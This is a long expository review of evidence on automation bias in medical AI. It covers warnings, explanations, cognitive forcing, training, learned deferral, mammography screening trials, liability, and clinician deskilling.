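Ihsan Qazi's team tested a warning in a second trial, posted in June 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a rating of the recommendation at hand, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average confidence of three LLMs from different developers. The trial's registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three had also supplied the advice. The light was red if average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only if all three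 LLMs had complete confidence.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, and the published abstract does not report the flawed and sound cases separately. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, or roughly half the amount by which planted errors seem to have lowered scores in the team's first trial. If the warnings also made physicians doubt good advice and lose three points on each sound case, the gain on the flawed ones was about 18. But a reassuring light may instead have encouraged physicians to accept good advice. Part of the gain would then have come from greater reliance, and the warnings would have helped physicians catch fewer errors than the 7.6-point average suggests.

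The traffic light probably had more effect than the accuracy figure, because a physician cannot work out from a single overall figure which recommendation to doubt. The trial tested the two together, so this is a guess.

A light that is accurate in the trial will be less reliable in a hospital for two reasons. The first is that the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and the three models may have detected these more easily than they would the mistakes GPT-5.1 makes unprompted. A model is bad at detecting errors it rates as plausible, and models trained on similar text may rate the same errors as plausible. The second is arithmetic. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones.

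| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice with a red light | 400 | 40 |
| Right advice with a red light | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights on wrong advice | 89% | 30% |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 100 | 10 |

The light detects errors equally well in both columns, but with the more accurate tool, seven in ten red lights are false alarms. Physicians who check every red light will spend most of that effort on correct recommendations, and some will start to ignore the color, as staff do with sepsis alerts that go off too often. The ten wrong recommendations without a red light are also more dangerous than before if physicians assume the other colors mean they don't need to check.

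A system that can recognize doubtful advice could also withhold it. At a 2026 meeting on AI in transplant medicine, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI outperformed 78 percent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but using it did not improve their average performance because they gave its advice too little weight. Its advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing the AI's advice only when clinicians are unsure. That would spare them some bad advice, but it would not help clinicians who are confident but wrong.

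### Explanations

An explanation gives a clinician something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The effort required for checking partly determines which effect is stronger. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it.

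Jabbour's image explanations barely reduced the harm from a biased model, perhaps because clinicians still had to interpret the X-ray to use them. The muscle test that Qazi's team invented for its first trial was much easier to check.

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist typed in a diagnosis for 20 real cases with scans. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes and did not add any errors to its output.

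| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first choice was correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges show how the figures varied depending on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists who read this reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a plain answer (0.3 to 14.2).

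Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last row of the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who read the reasoning gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a plain answer. The reasoning seems to have made them somewhat more willing to accept correct advice.

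Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason this way made it right on one more case in 20. That alone could account for one to five points of the 7.2-point advantage, depending on how well radiologists would have done on that case with the wrong advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. But they pointed out that this excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favored step-by-step reasoning. The advantage may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

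The result for the list is more worrying because doctors are taught to think in lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists see the five named options as complete and choose among them without considering others. Alternatively, the list's wrong answers may have been more tempting. The list was wrong on more cases than the other outputs, and nobody recorded what these radiologists would have said without it.

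Other evidence suggests that explanations help people who can test them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In Xu's dermatology experiments, medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced physicians did. Xu told Columbia University that for a less experienced person, the explanation may itself become part of the evidence.

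An LLM's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer. That matters to an engineer who wants to understand the model, but less to a physician, who mainly needs to know whether the stated reasons are true of the patient and justify the diagnosis. Spitzer's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain answers, so they take about half a minute longer to read per case at an ordinary reading speed.

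### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgment so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs." In 2021, the computer scientist Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested it on AI advice with members of the public. The AI gave its advice after a delay, only on request, or only after the person had made a decision. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

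Brode's recommendation to judge first is the third kind of forcing function, so later results with the method, which are mixed, bear on it. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. All three forcing functions tested failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This is a serious weakness, because such people are probably the most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

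Requiring people to wait or fill in a box before they see the AI's answer doesn't ensure that they think about the patient. A resident with a dozen patients waiting may type the first plausible diagnosis to get to the answer. The extra step would then take time and give little protection. The method may also have been harder to apply to the psychiatric task, because a person who stops to think about a violence-risk estimate has no scan or blood test to compare it with.

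A forcing function is probably most useful when it is rare and specific. For example, software could prompt a physician for a written reason only when they are about to replace their own diagnosis with the AI's. This would leave most cases uninterrupted, but it would not slow down a physician who had accepted the AI's answer from the start.

### Training courses

Hospitals often try training first because it requires no change to the software. Its effect on over-reliance is largely unknown, and Qazi's trials could not measure it because all the physicians in them were trained.

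To measure the benefit of training, researchers would have to randomize physicians twice, once to training or no training and once to sound or flawed advice. Training works as intended if it reduces the loss from flawed advice without reducing the gain from sound advice. Because this experiment compares two differences, it needs about four times as many people as one that measures a single difference with the same precision. Qazi's first trial estimated one difference to within about six points with 44 physicians, so this experiment would need around 176 to be as precise.

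Course designers are moving from lectures toward practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot built into a web exercise on diagnosis.

The AI can also do some of the teaching. Bihorac describes a trial in China that randomly assigned 496 fourth-year medical students to different forms of AI help or none. One AI answered questions on request, while another gave no answers and asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the tools were withdrawn, 24.6 percent of students who had started with the questioning AI correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4 percent of those who could get answers from the start and 9 percent of those who had no AI. The comparison uses one case and the 389 students included in the analysis. The students were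 tested without AI, so the result does not show whether they would be better at rejecting its mistakes.

### Team simulation

The other measures act on one clinician at a time, but a team can go wrong even when every member has sensible doubts, if nobody voices them. Hospitals already use simulated emergencies to practice speaking up, and Shaikh and Eppich propose adding AI to them. Before the exercise, an instructor would tell the team the AI's role and known limits. During it, the AI would sometimes be wrong, so staff could practice overriding it without endangering a patient. Afterwards, the team would discuss how it had responded to the AI, including whether anyone had failed to ask for information the AI had.

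In transactive memory terms, the briefing gives everyone the same directory entry for the tool, and the discussion lets them correct it together, which a traffic light on one physician's screen can't do.

Shaikh and Eppich want the simulated AI to have the same delays, expressions of uncertainty and failures as real products. A tool that is always clear and easy to work with would prepare staff poorly for a real one. The scenarios also need a realistic mix of right and wrong advice. If the AI is wrong in every exercise, staff will learn to pass by rejecting its advice, and they may do the same on the ward.

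Researchers have yet to show that any of this changes what happens on the ward. The scales instructors use to rate teamwork in operating rooms and emergencies cover how people deal with each other, but not whether a team trusted the AI appropriately or was right to override it. Shaikh and Eppich also call for studies that follow trainees from simulation into practice, and for training the instructors, few of whom have run a scenario with an AI in it. Simulation is expensive too, because it takes a whole team away from patients at once.

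### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence that a measure works would be better decisions in a trial that randomly assigns clinicians and gives them both right and wrong advice. The ranking below uses that standard.

| | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Case-by-case warnings | Higher scores in a randomized trial with 72 physicians | Whether the gain came on flawed or sound cases, and whether it holds for unplanted errors |
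| 2. Step-by-step explanations | Higher accuracy in a randomized experiment with 101 radiologists | Whether physicians reject more wrong advice than with a plain answer |
| 3. Judging before seeing the advice | Less deference in the dermatology experiments, but no significant difference in scores between Everett's two groups | A comparison of the two orders with enough wrong advice |
| 4. Other cognitive forcing | Less over-reliance among members of the public, but failure in psychiatric risk decisions | A successful test with clinicians |
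| 5. Training courses | Trials in which every physician had taken a course | An untrained comparison group |
| 6. Team simulation with AI | Proposals | Any measured effect on reliance |

The first two places in the ranking could easily change. Warnings rank first because of one trial whose confidence interval begins just above zero, and they would move down if a study showed that false red lights do as much harm as true ones prevent.

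A hospital might still reasonably start with the third measure, in which the physician and the AI commit to separate answers. This adds about a minute and a half per case and lets the hospital count harmful and helpful switches. It would need those counts to find out whether a warning or a training course had worked on its own staff.

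## Dividing cases and responsibility between clinicians and AI

A hospital that records separate answers from its physicians and its AI can count how often physicians switch answers and also work out which cases need both, which the AI could handle alone, and which a clinician should decide without the AI's advice.

### Defer, check or decide alone

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu divide clinical tasks into four zones, based on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate and how much their errors differ. The simplified version below adds a suggested policy for each combination.

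| | Mostly different errors | Mostly the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more accurate** | Start from the AI's answer and check it | Defer to the AI |
| **Clinician more accurate** | Clinician decides and uses the AI as a check | Clinician decides alone |

When a clinician and an AI disagree, the answer from whichever is more accurate should stand unless there is a good reason to prefer the other. Whether checking the AI is worth the clinician's time depends on how much their errors overlap, because the clinician can correct the AI only on cases that the AI gets wrong and the clinician gets right.

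Suppose a clinician is right in 80 percent of cases and an AI in 90 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.1), so at least one is right in 98 percent. If the AI is wrong only in cases where the clinician is also wrong, at least one is right in 90 percent, the same as the AI alone.

| Overlap in errors | Both wrong | At least one right | AI errors the clinician could correct |
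|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong on the same case | 0% | 100% | All |
| Independent | 2% | 98% | 80% |
| AI errs only where the clinician does | 10% | 90% | None |

These are upper limits, which a team reaches only by choosing correctly every time the two answers differ. A more modest goal is to do better than the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, a clinician's check achieves this when

share of the AI's wrong answers corrected ÷ share of its right answers spoiled > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

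The ratio must exceed 4 for an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. The clinician in the thousand-case example had a ratio of 7 with an AI that was 90 percent accurate, and so did worse than the AI alone.

A clinician's check that once helped can become harmful as the AI improves. A clinician who corrects 30 percent of an AI's errors but spoils 5 percent of its right answers helps only while the AI is less than about 86 percent accurate. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) proposes that the division of tasks between people and AI should change as the AI improves, and identifies a "zone of uncertainty" where dividing them is hardest. In this example, the decision would be hard when the AI's accuracy was near 86 percent, because a hospital would need a precise measurement to know whether the clinician's checks were helping.

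The calculation weights all errors equally. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, a radiologist who catches one missed cancer but orders several unnecessary scans may be worth having, even if fewer answers are correct overall.

Overlap between the clinician's errors and the AI's also affects how much their agreement should reassure the clinician. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described reading a chest X-ray, forming a view, consulting the AI and then returning to the image. One with 18 years' experience said that if the AI flagged the same area, "then we're done." With two possible answers and the accuracies above, an agreed answer is wrong about one time in 37 if the errors are independent, but one time in nine if the AI errs only on cases the clinician also gets wrong.

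Hospitals can measure how much the clinician's and the AI's errors overlap by collecting separate answers from each on cases whose true diagnosis later becomes known. In 200 such cases, an AI that is right 90 percent of the time makes about 20 errors. A clinician who is right 80 percent of the time would be right on about 16 of those 20 cases if the errors were independent, and on none if the AI erred only where the clinician did. A sample of this size would distinguish the two extremes but estimate anything in between only roughly.

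### The cost of under-reliance

Four studies show how far physicians fall short of an AI, or match it, on written or simulated cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested GPT-4 with American physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that ended in May 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported on a trial of commercial diagnostic software in September 2026, and Microsoft announced a study the following month in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

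| | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the United States (median reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| LLM in Pakistan (mean reasoning score) | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Rheumatology software (leading diagnosis correct) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Microsoft's system on very hard cases (diagnosis correct) | 36% | Not tested | 83% |

The scoring differed between studies, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

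Goh and colleagues' trial took place in late 2023 with a model that later ones have far surpassed, but it drew attention to the possibility that physicians waste good advice. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary references. The model alone scored 18 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4, but the physicians with access to it scored only two points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8 points).

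All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4. Some of the shortfall may be under-reliance, but some probably came from how they prompted the model. The researchers had refined their own prompt and submitted it with each case, while nine of the 25 physicians with access had used ChatGPT at most once before the trial. A physician who asks a vague question and gets a vague answer has not rejected good advice. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, so hurried physicians may have lost points by writing down less than they knew.

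The trial formally compared GPT-4 alone only with the physicians who lacked access to it. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because the model went through the six cases only three times. In Everett and colleagues' later trial, physicians who saw a purpose-built system's answer first scored almost as well as the AI alone, which suggests that how physicians work with the AI matters.

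In the Pakistani trial, 58 physicians with AI training completed up to six cases in 75 minutes. After adjustment, physicians who could use an LLM scored 27.5 points higher than those without one (22.8 to 32.2), and the LLM alone scored another 11.5 points higher (5.5 to 17.5). Access to the LLM therefore closed about 70 percent of the gap between physicians without it and the LLM alone, compared with 11 percent in Goh and colleagues' trial.

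All the physicians had been trained, as in Qazi's trials, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of access to the LLM, not of the training, though the trial's abstract calls for more AI education. These physicians also had more room to improve, since those without the LLM averaged only 42.6 percent. A physician who is often unsure may accept advice more readily than one who usually gets the case right.

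In the rheumatology trial, called ALLIANCE, the software helped physicians no more than an ordinary search did. Johannes Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and gave them three published cases of rare disease. Half used Prof. Valmed, an LLM certified for medical use in Europe, and half used their normal resources. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), diagnostic accuracy rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent in the group with the software and from 23.3 to 35.0 percent in the other.

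Physicians with the software needed 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those without it. Halving the time without losing accuracy is a benefit, but their average confidence rose from 39 to 57 percent even though only a third of their answers were right. A physician this confident in a wrong answer may not order the test that would correct it. Knitza and colleagues found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance.

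Whether these physicians could have done better by combining their own knowledge with the software's depends on how far their errors overlapped. Depending on that overlap, at least one of the two was right in 33 to 56 percent of cases. If the overlap was complete, the physicians got everything they could out of the software. The trial also had only three cases, so Prof. Valmed's score of 33.3 percent, which it would get by diagnosing one of them correctly every time, is weak evidence of how it performs in rheumatology as a whole.

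Microsoft's study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36 percent of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

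The study did not test physicians and the AI together. It also compared the system with physicians working alone, who would normally call specialists about such puzzling cases. A team with a good directory of who knows what might have done considerably better than 36 percent.

The rule for checking shows how hard it would be for one physician to improve on this system. If the physician's errors were independent of the AI's, the physician would know the answer to 36 percent of the cases the AI got wrong. Even if the physician corrected all of those cases, accuracy would rise above 83 percent only if the physician overturned less than about 7 percent of the AI's right answers. The physician would initially disagree with 64 percent of those right answers, and so would have to accept the AI's answer in nearly nine in ten of these disagreements.

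Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The comparison could show how much the system's errors differ from the physicians'. Testing whether physicians can use those differences would require another study.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

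A hospital can decide in advance how much human attention each kind of case gets, instead of asking one clinician to decide how much to trust an AI on every case. Breast screening suits this approach because the task is narrow and repeated thousands of times. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* separates such perceptual tasks from open-ended reasoning and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomized trials.

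MASAI, the largest of the breast screening trials, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening in 2021 and 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, so at least one person read every scan. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more.

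| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers found by the end of follow-up | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported these results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The improvement in the first row was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not significant, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

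The software reduced the number of readings by sending about 90 percent of mammograms to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With two readings for the rest, that averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45 percent. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, a cut of 44.2 percent. These counts do not show how much time radiologists saved. If the marks and scores made each reading take 20 percent longer, the saving in time would be about 33 percent.

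The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent also partly reflects extra cancers that would not otherwise have come to light before the next screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 6.4 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the cancers diagnosed between screenings brings the totals to about 8.0 and 6.8. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so the difference of about 1.2 per 1,000 represents these extra cancers. Finding some of them early probably helped the women, but others might never have caused trouble. It is somewhat reassuring that the improvement appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

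The Swedish trial is also relevant to omission errors. In the Nottingham experiment, readers with AI missed more of the cancers that the software had failed to mark. Swedish radiologists may also have been too easily reassured by low scores, but if so, the arrangement as a whole made up for it, since no more cancers surfaced between screenings. The trial tested the scores, marks and sorting together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from its results.

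Other screening programs have divided the work differently.

| Arrangement | Cancers detected, compared with usual reading |
|---|---|
| AI sorts scans to one or two radiologists and marks suspicious areas (MASAI, Sweden) | 29% more (95% confidence interval 9 to 51% more) |
| AI replaces one of two radiologists (ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden) | 4% more (0 to 9% more) |
| AI reads without a radiologist (ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden) | 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more) |
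| AI assists a single radiologist (AI-STREAM, South Korea) | 13.8% more |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined the three trials into one estimate, a 13 percent increase, but advised readers not to use it because the trials addressed different questions. That advice is sound, because a hospital needs to know which arrangement produced a result, and an average across several arrangements doesn't show that.

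ScreenTrustCAD also tried the AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the radiologists did not see the AI's result when they read the scans. A scan that scored above a set level went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement keeps all three opinions independent, but it saves no reading and adds scans to discuss. A program short of radiologists would prefer the Swedish sorting, and one that mainly wanted to find more cancers might prefer the third reader.

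### Learned deferral

In the MASAI trial, the trial's designers chose the score at which a scan needed a second reader. With learned deferral, a model trained on past cases selects which new cases go to a human, and the AI's answer is final for the rest.

To build such a system, developers need past cases with the AI's answer, a clinician's independent answer and the true diagnosis. From these, the model learns to estimate how likely each of them is to be right on a given kind of case. It then sends a new case to the clinician if

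chance the clinician is right − chance the AI is right > *c*

where *c* is the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies the clinician's time. Take the two case types from the earlier example, and set *c* at 5 percentage points. The physician is 20 points more accurate on the first type, so those cases go to the physician. On the second type the AI is 35 points better and keeps the case. At a *c* of 25 points, the AI would keep everything, which might suit a clinic with hardly any physicians but would lose ten points of overall accuracy.

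*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* divided CT scans between an AI and radiologists to assess liver fibrosis, scarring that doctors grade in stages up to cirrhosis. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, and the AI was better at early fibrosis. A decision model chose which of them would read each scan, and only 8 to 26 percent went to a radiologist. On an index of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.92 on scans from the developers' own data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two outside sets. An earlier system called CoDoC makes the same kind of choice using the AI's confidence scores.

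One advantage of learned deferral over giving advice is that a clinician who receives a case without the AI's answer cannot over-rely on it. The liver study's researchers had this in mind, noting that AI results can bias radiologists and that senior radiologists may stick to their own judgment anyway. In effect, the decision model stores information about what the AI is good at and uses it to assign every case, so nobody has to remember it.

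The entries can still be wrong. A model trained on the readings of experienced radiologists may send a trainee cases that the trainee handles badly. The model may also make confident errors on images from a scanner or patient group that was rare in its training data, and the AI keeps those cases instead of sending them to a clinician.

If clinicians never look at the cases the AI handles alone, nobody will notice its errors in them. Hospitals could send clinicians a random sample of these cases. Suppose the AI decides 8,000 cases a year by itself and clinicians review 5 percent of them, or 400. If the AI's error rate rose from 2 to 5 percent, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from 8 to 20, a change too large to put down to chance. The review would take little time compared with reading all 8,000 cases. It would also give clinicians some ordinary cases, which may help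 them keep up their skills.

Under learned deferral, even a well-monitored AI acts autonomously on every case it does not pass to a clinician. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, distinguishes autonomous AI from AI that works alongside a radiologist and calls for rigorous scrutiny of both.

### Who has to know

A transactive memory system assigns duties as well as knowledge. A team relies on its pharmacist to get the dose right and expects the pharmacist to explain any error. An AI can hold the knowledge, but it cannot answer to a patient's family or lose a license. Team members therefore have to be responsible for knowing what the AI has recommended and where it is unreliable.

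In April 2024, the US Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, published a policy on AI. Ashoo quotes it as holding the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The policy accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but they must still interpret the output and justify their decisions.

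Ashoo considers this a sensible expectation for 2024 but doubts that physicians can still meet it, given how many AI errors they miss. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) raises a similar concern about keeping a "human in the loop," which assumes that people review AI output effectively and consistently. They do not always do so. The boards' policy fits learned deferral especially badly. If no physician saw the case, the obvious people to hold responsible are those who bought the system, set *c* and chose how many cases to sample.

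Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, puts part of the duty on developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes much diagnostic software. Developers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial.

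The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyze medical images do not qualify. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

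The FDA's condition concerns what clinicians are able to review, but the experiments suggest that this ability poorly predicts whether they actually review it. Hospitals still have to give physicians time to do so.

### Does liability encourage deference?

Physicians who disagree with an AI may also worry about how the disagreement will look in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes mock-jury experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In one invented case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7 percent of jurors sided with the plaintiff. In both cases, jurors were more lenient toward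 the radiologist when the AI had missed the problem too.

The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. If an AI also missed the bleed, it was probably hard to see, and if the AI flagged it, the radiologist had a reason to look again. But a flag is weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 18 of those along with 5 percent of the other 980. Of its 67 flags, 49 (73 percent) are false. A radiologist should dismiss most of these flags, but a jury sees only the one wrongly dismissed. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning the AI's error rate.

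Liability probably pushes clinicians toward more testing, which means deferring to the AI mainly when it raises an alarm. Ordering another scan after a false flag carries little risk for the radiologist, while dismissing a true one could lead to a lawsuit. Bernstein fears more of this "defensive medicine," which raises costs and makes patients anxious. When the AI finds nothing but the radiologist is suspicious, the same fear of a lawsuit encourages the radiologist to overrule the AI and order the test.

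Physicians can also be held responsible when they follow the AI. The medical boards' policy holds them accountable for harm from bad advice they accepted. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system or regulators. They argued that too much responsibility shifts to physicians because people think physicians control the technology.

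All of this concerns what jurors and members of the public think, and there are few real court decisions. Nobody seems to have measured whether the fear of a lawsuit changes what clinicians do with AI advice. Researchers could give radiologists the same scans and AI flags, and tell a randomly chosen half that the hospital will keep a record of every flag they dismiss. If those radiologists followed up more false flags than the others, the record would be encouraging deference. That matters because hospitals also need such records to find out whether their clinicians overrule the AI wisely.

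Bernstein's team found that double-checking the AI's results could improve jurors' view of a doctor's care, though it takes time. The American Medical Association wants developers to bear more of the burden. In November 2026 it called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Disclosure would help physicians and juries judge how much a flag means. If the shield were worded to protect physicians who accepted an AI's bad advice but not those who mistakenly rejected its good advice, it would give physicians a new reason to defer to the AI.

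## What happens to human knowledge and skill over time

Policies that hold physicians responsible for an AI's advice assume that physicians can still judge a case without it. Transactive memory theory gives a reason to doubt that this ability will last, because people stop learning about a subject once they know a partner handles it. For example, someone whose spouse has done the taxes for 20 years may not know which forms to file.

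Relying on a partner's knowledge saves effort as long as the partner is available and right. If the partner is away, the household at least knows that something is missing, but if the partner makes a mistake, nobody else knows enough to notice. Similarly, an AI error in a hospital is more dangerous than an AI outage, because clinicians who have stopped practicing a task are poorly equipped to notice that the tool has done it wrong.

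### Remembering where to look

In 2011, Wegner and fellow psychologists Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu tested whether people treat computers as partners of this kind. In the first of their four experiments, people answered trivia questions and then named the colors of words, some of which were related to computers. They responded more slowly to the computer-related words, especially after hard questions. The researchers took this as a sign that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers.

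The other three experiments tested memory. People who believed that a computer would save a set of trivia statements recalled fewer of them later, and explicitly telling them to remember the statements made no significant difference. When the computer saved each statement in a named folder, people remembered the folders better than the statements. They tended to remember either a statement or its folder, but not both.

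The color-naming result failed to replicate in a 2018 project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A 2020 attempt that took up the original researchers' criticisms of that project also found no conclusive evidence for it. These failures don't bear directly on the memory experiments. Schooler and Storm did reproduce the memory effect, but only among people who had already seen that the computer kept what it saved. In 2024, Gong and Yang combined 35 studies and found that frequent internet searching was associated with changes in how people remember information. The association was weaker in people who already knew more.

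Schooler and Storm's condition fits the theory, since people should stop remembering things only when they trust the source to keep them. It also suggests that clinicians will stop learning sooner when they use a reliable AI than when they use an unreliable one, so their own knowledge may shrink most where the AI is most reliable. But these experiments tested memory for trivia within a single session, so they are weak evidence about whether a radiologist gets worse at reading scans over a year.

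In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher and colleagues found that people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated how much they knew without it. Clinicians who similarly overestimate what they know without an AI would not notice that they were losing knowledge, so they would see no need to practice.

AI could reduce what a team knows by letting clinicians' skills fade, by keeping trainees from acquiring them, or by making everyone's knowledge the same. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the first two deskilling and never-skilling, and adds mis-skilling, in which people learn something false from an AI's errors. One example is the physicians in Vinas's experiments who came to believe that a useless drug worked.

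### Skill that fades

*Ontological deskilling* describes the usual account of how skills fade, in which clinicians who hand a task to a machine lose chances to repeat it, be corrected and consolidate what they know. The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

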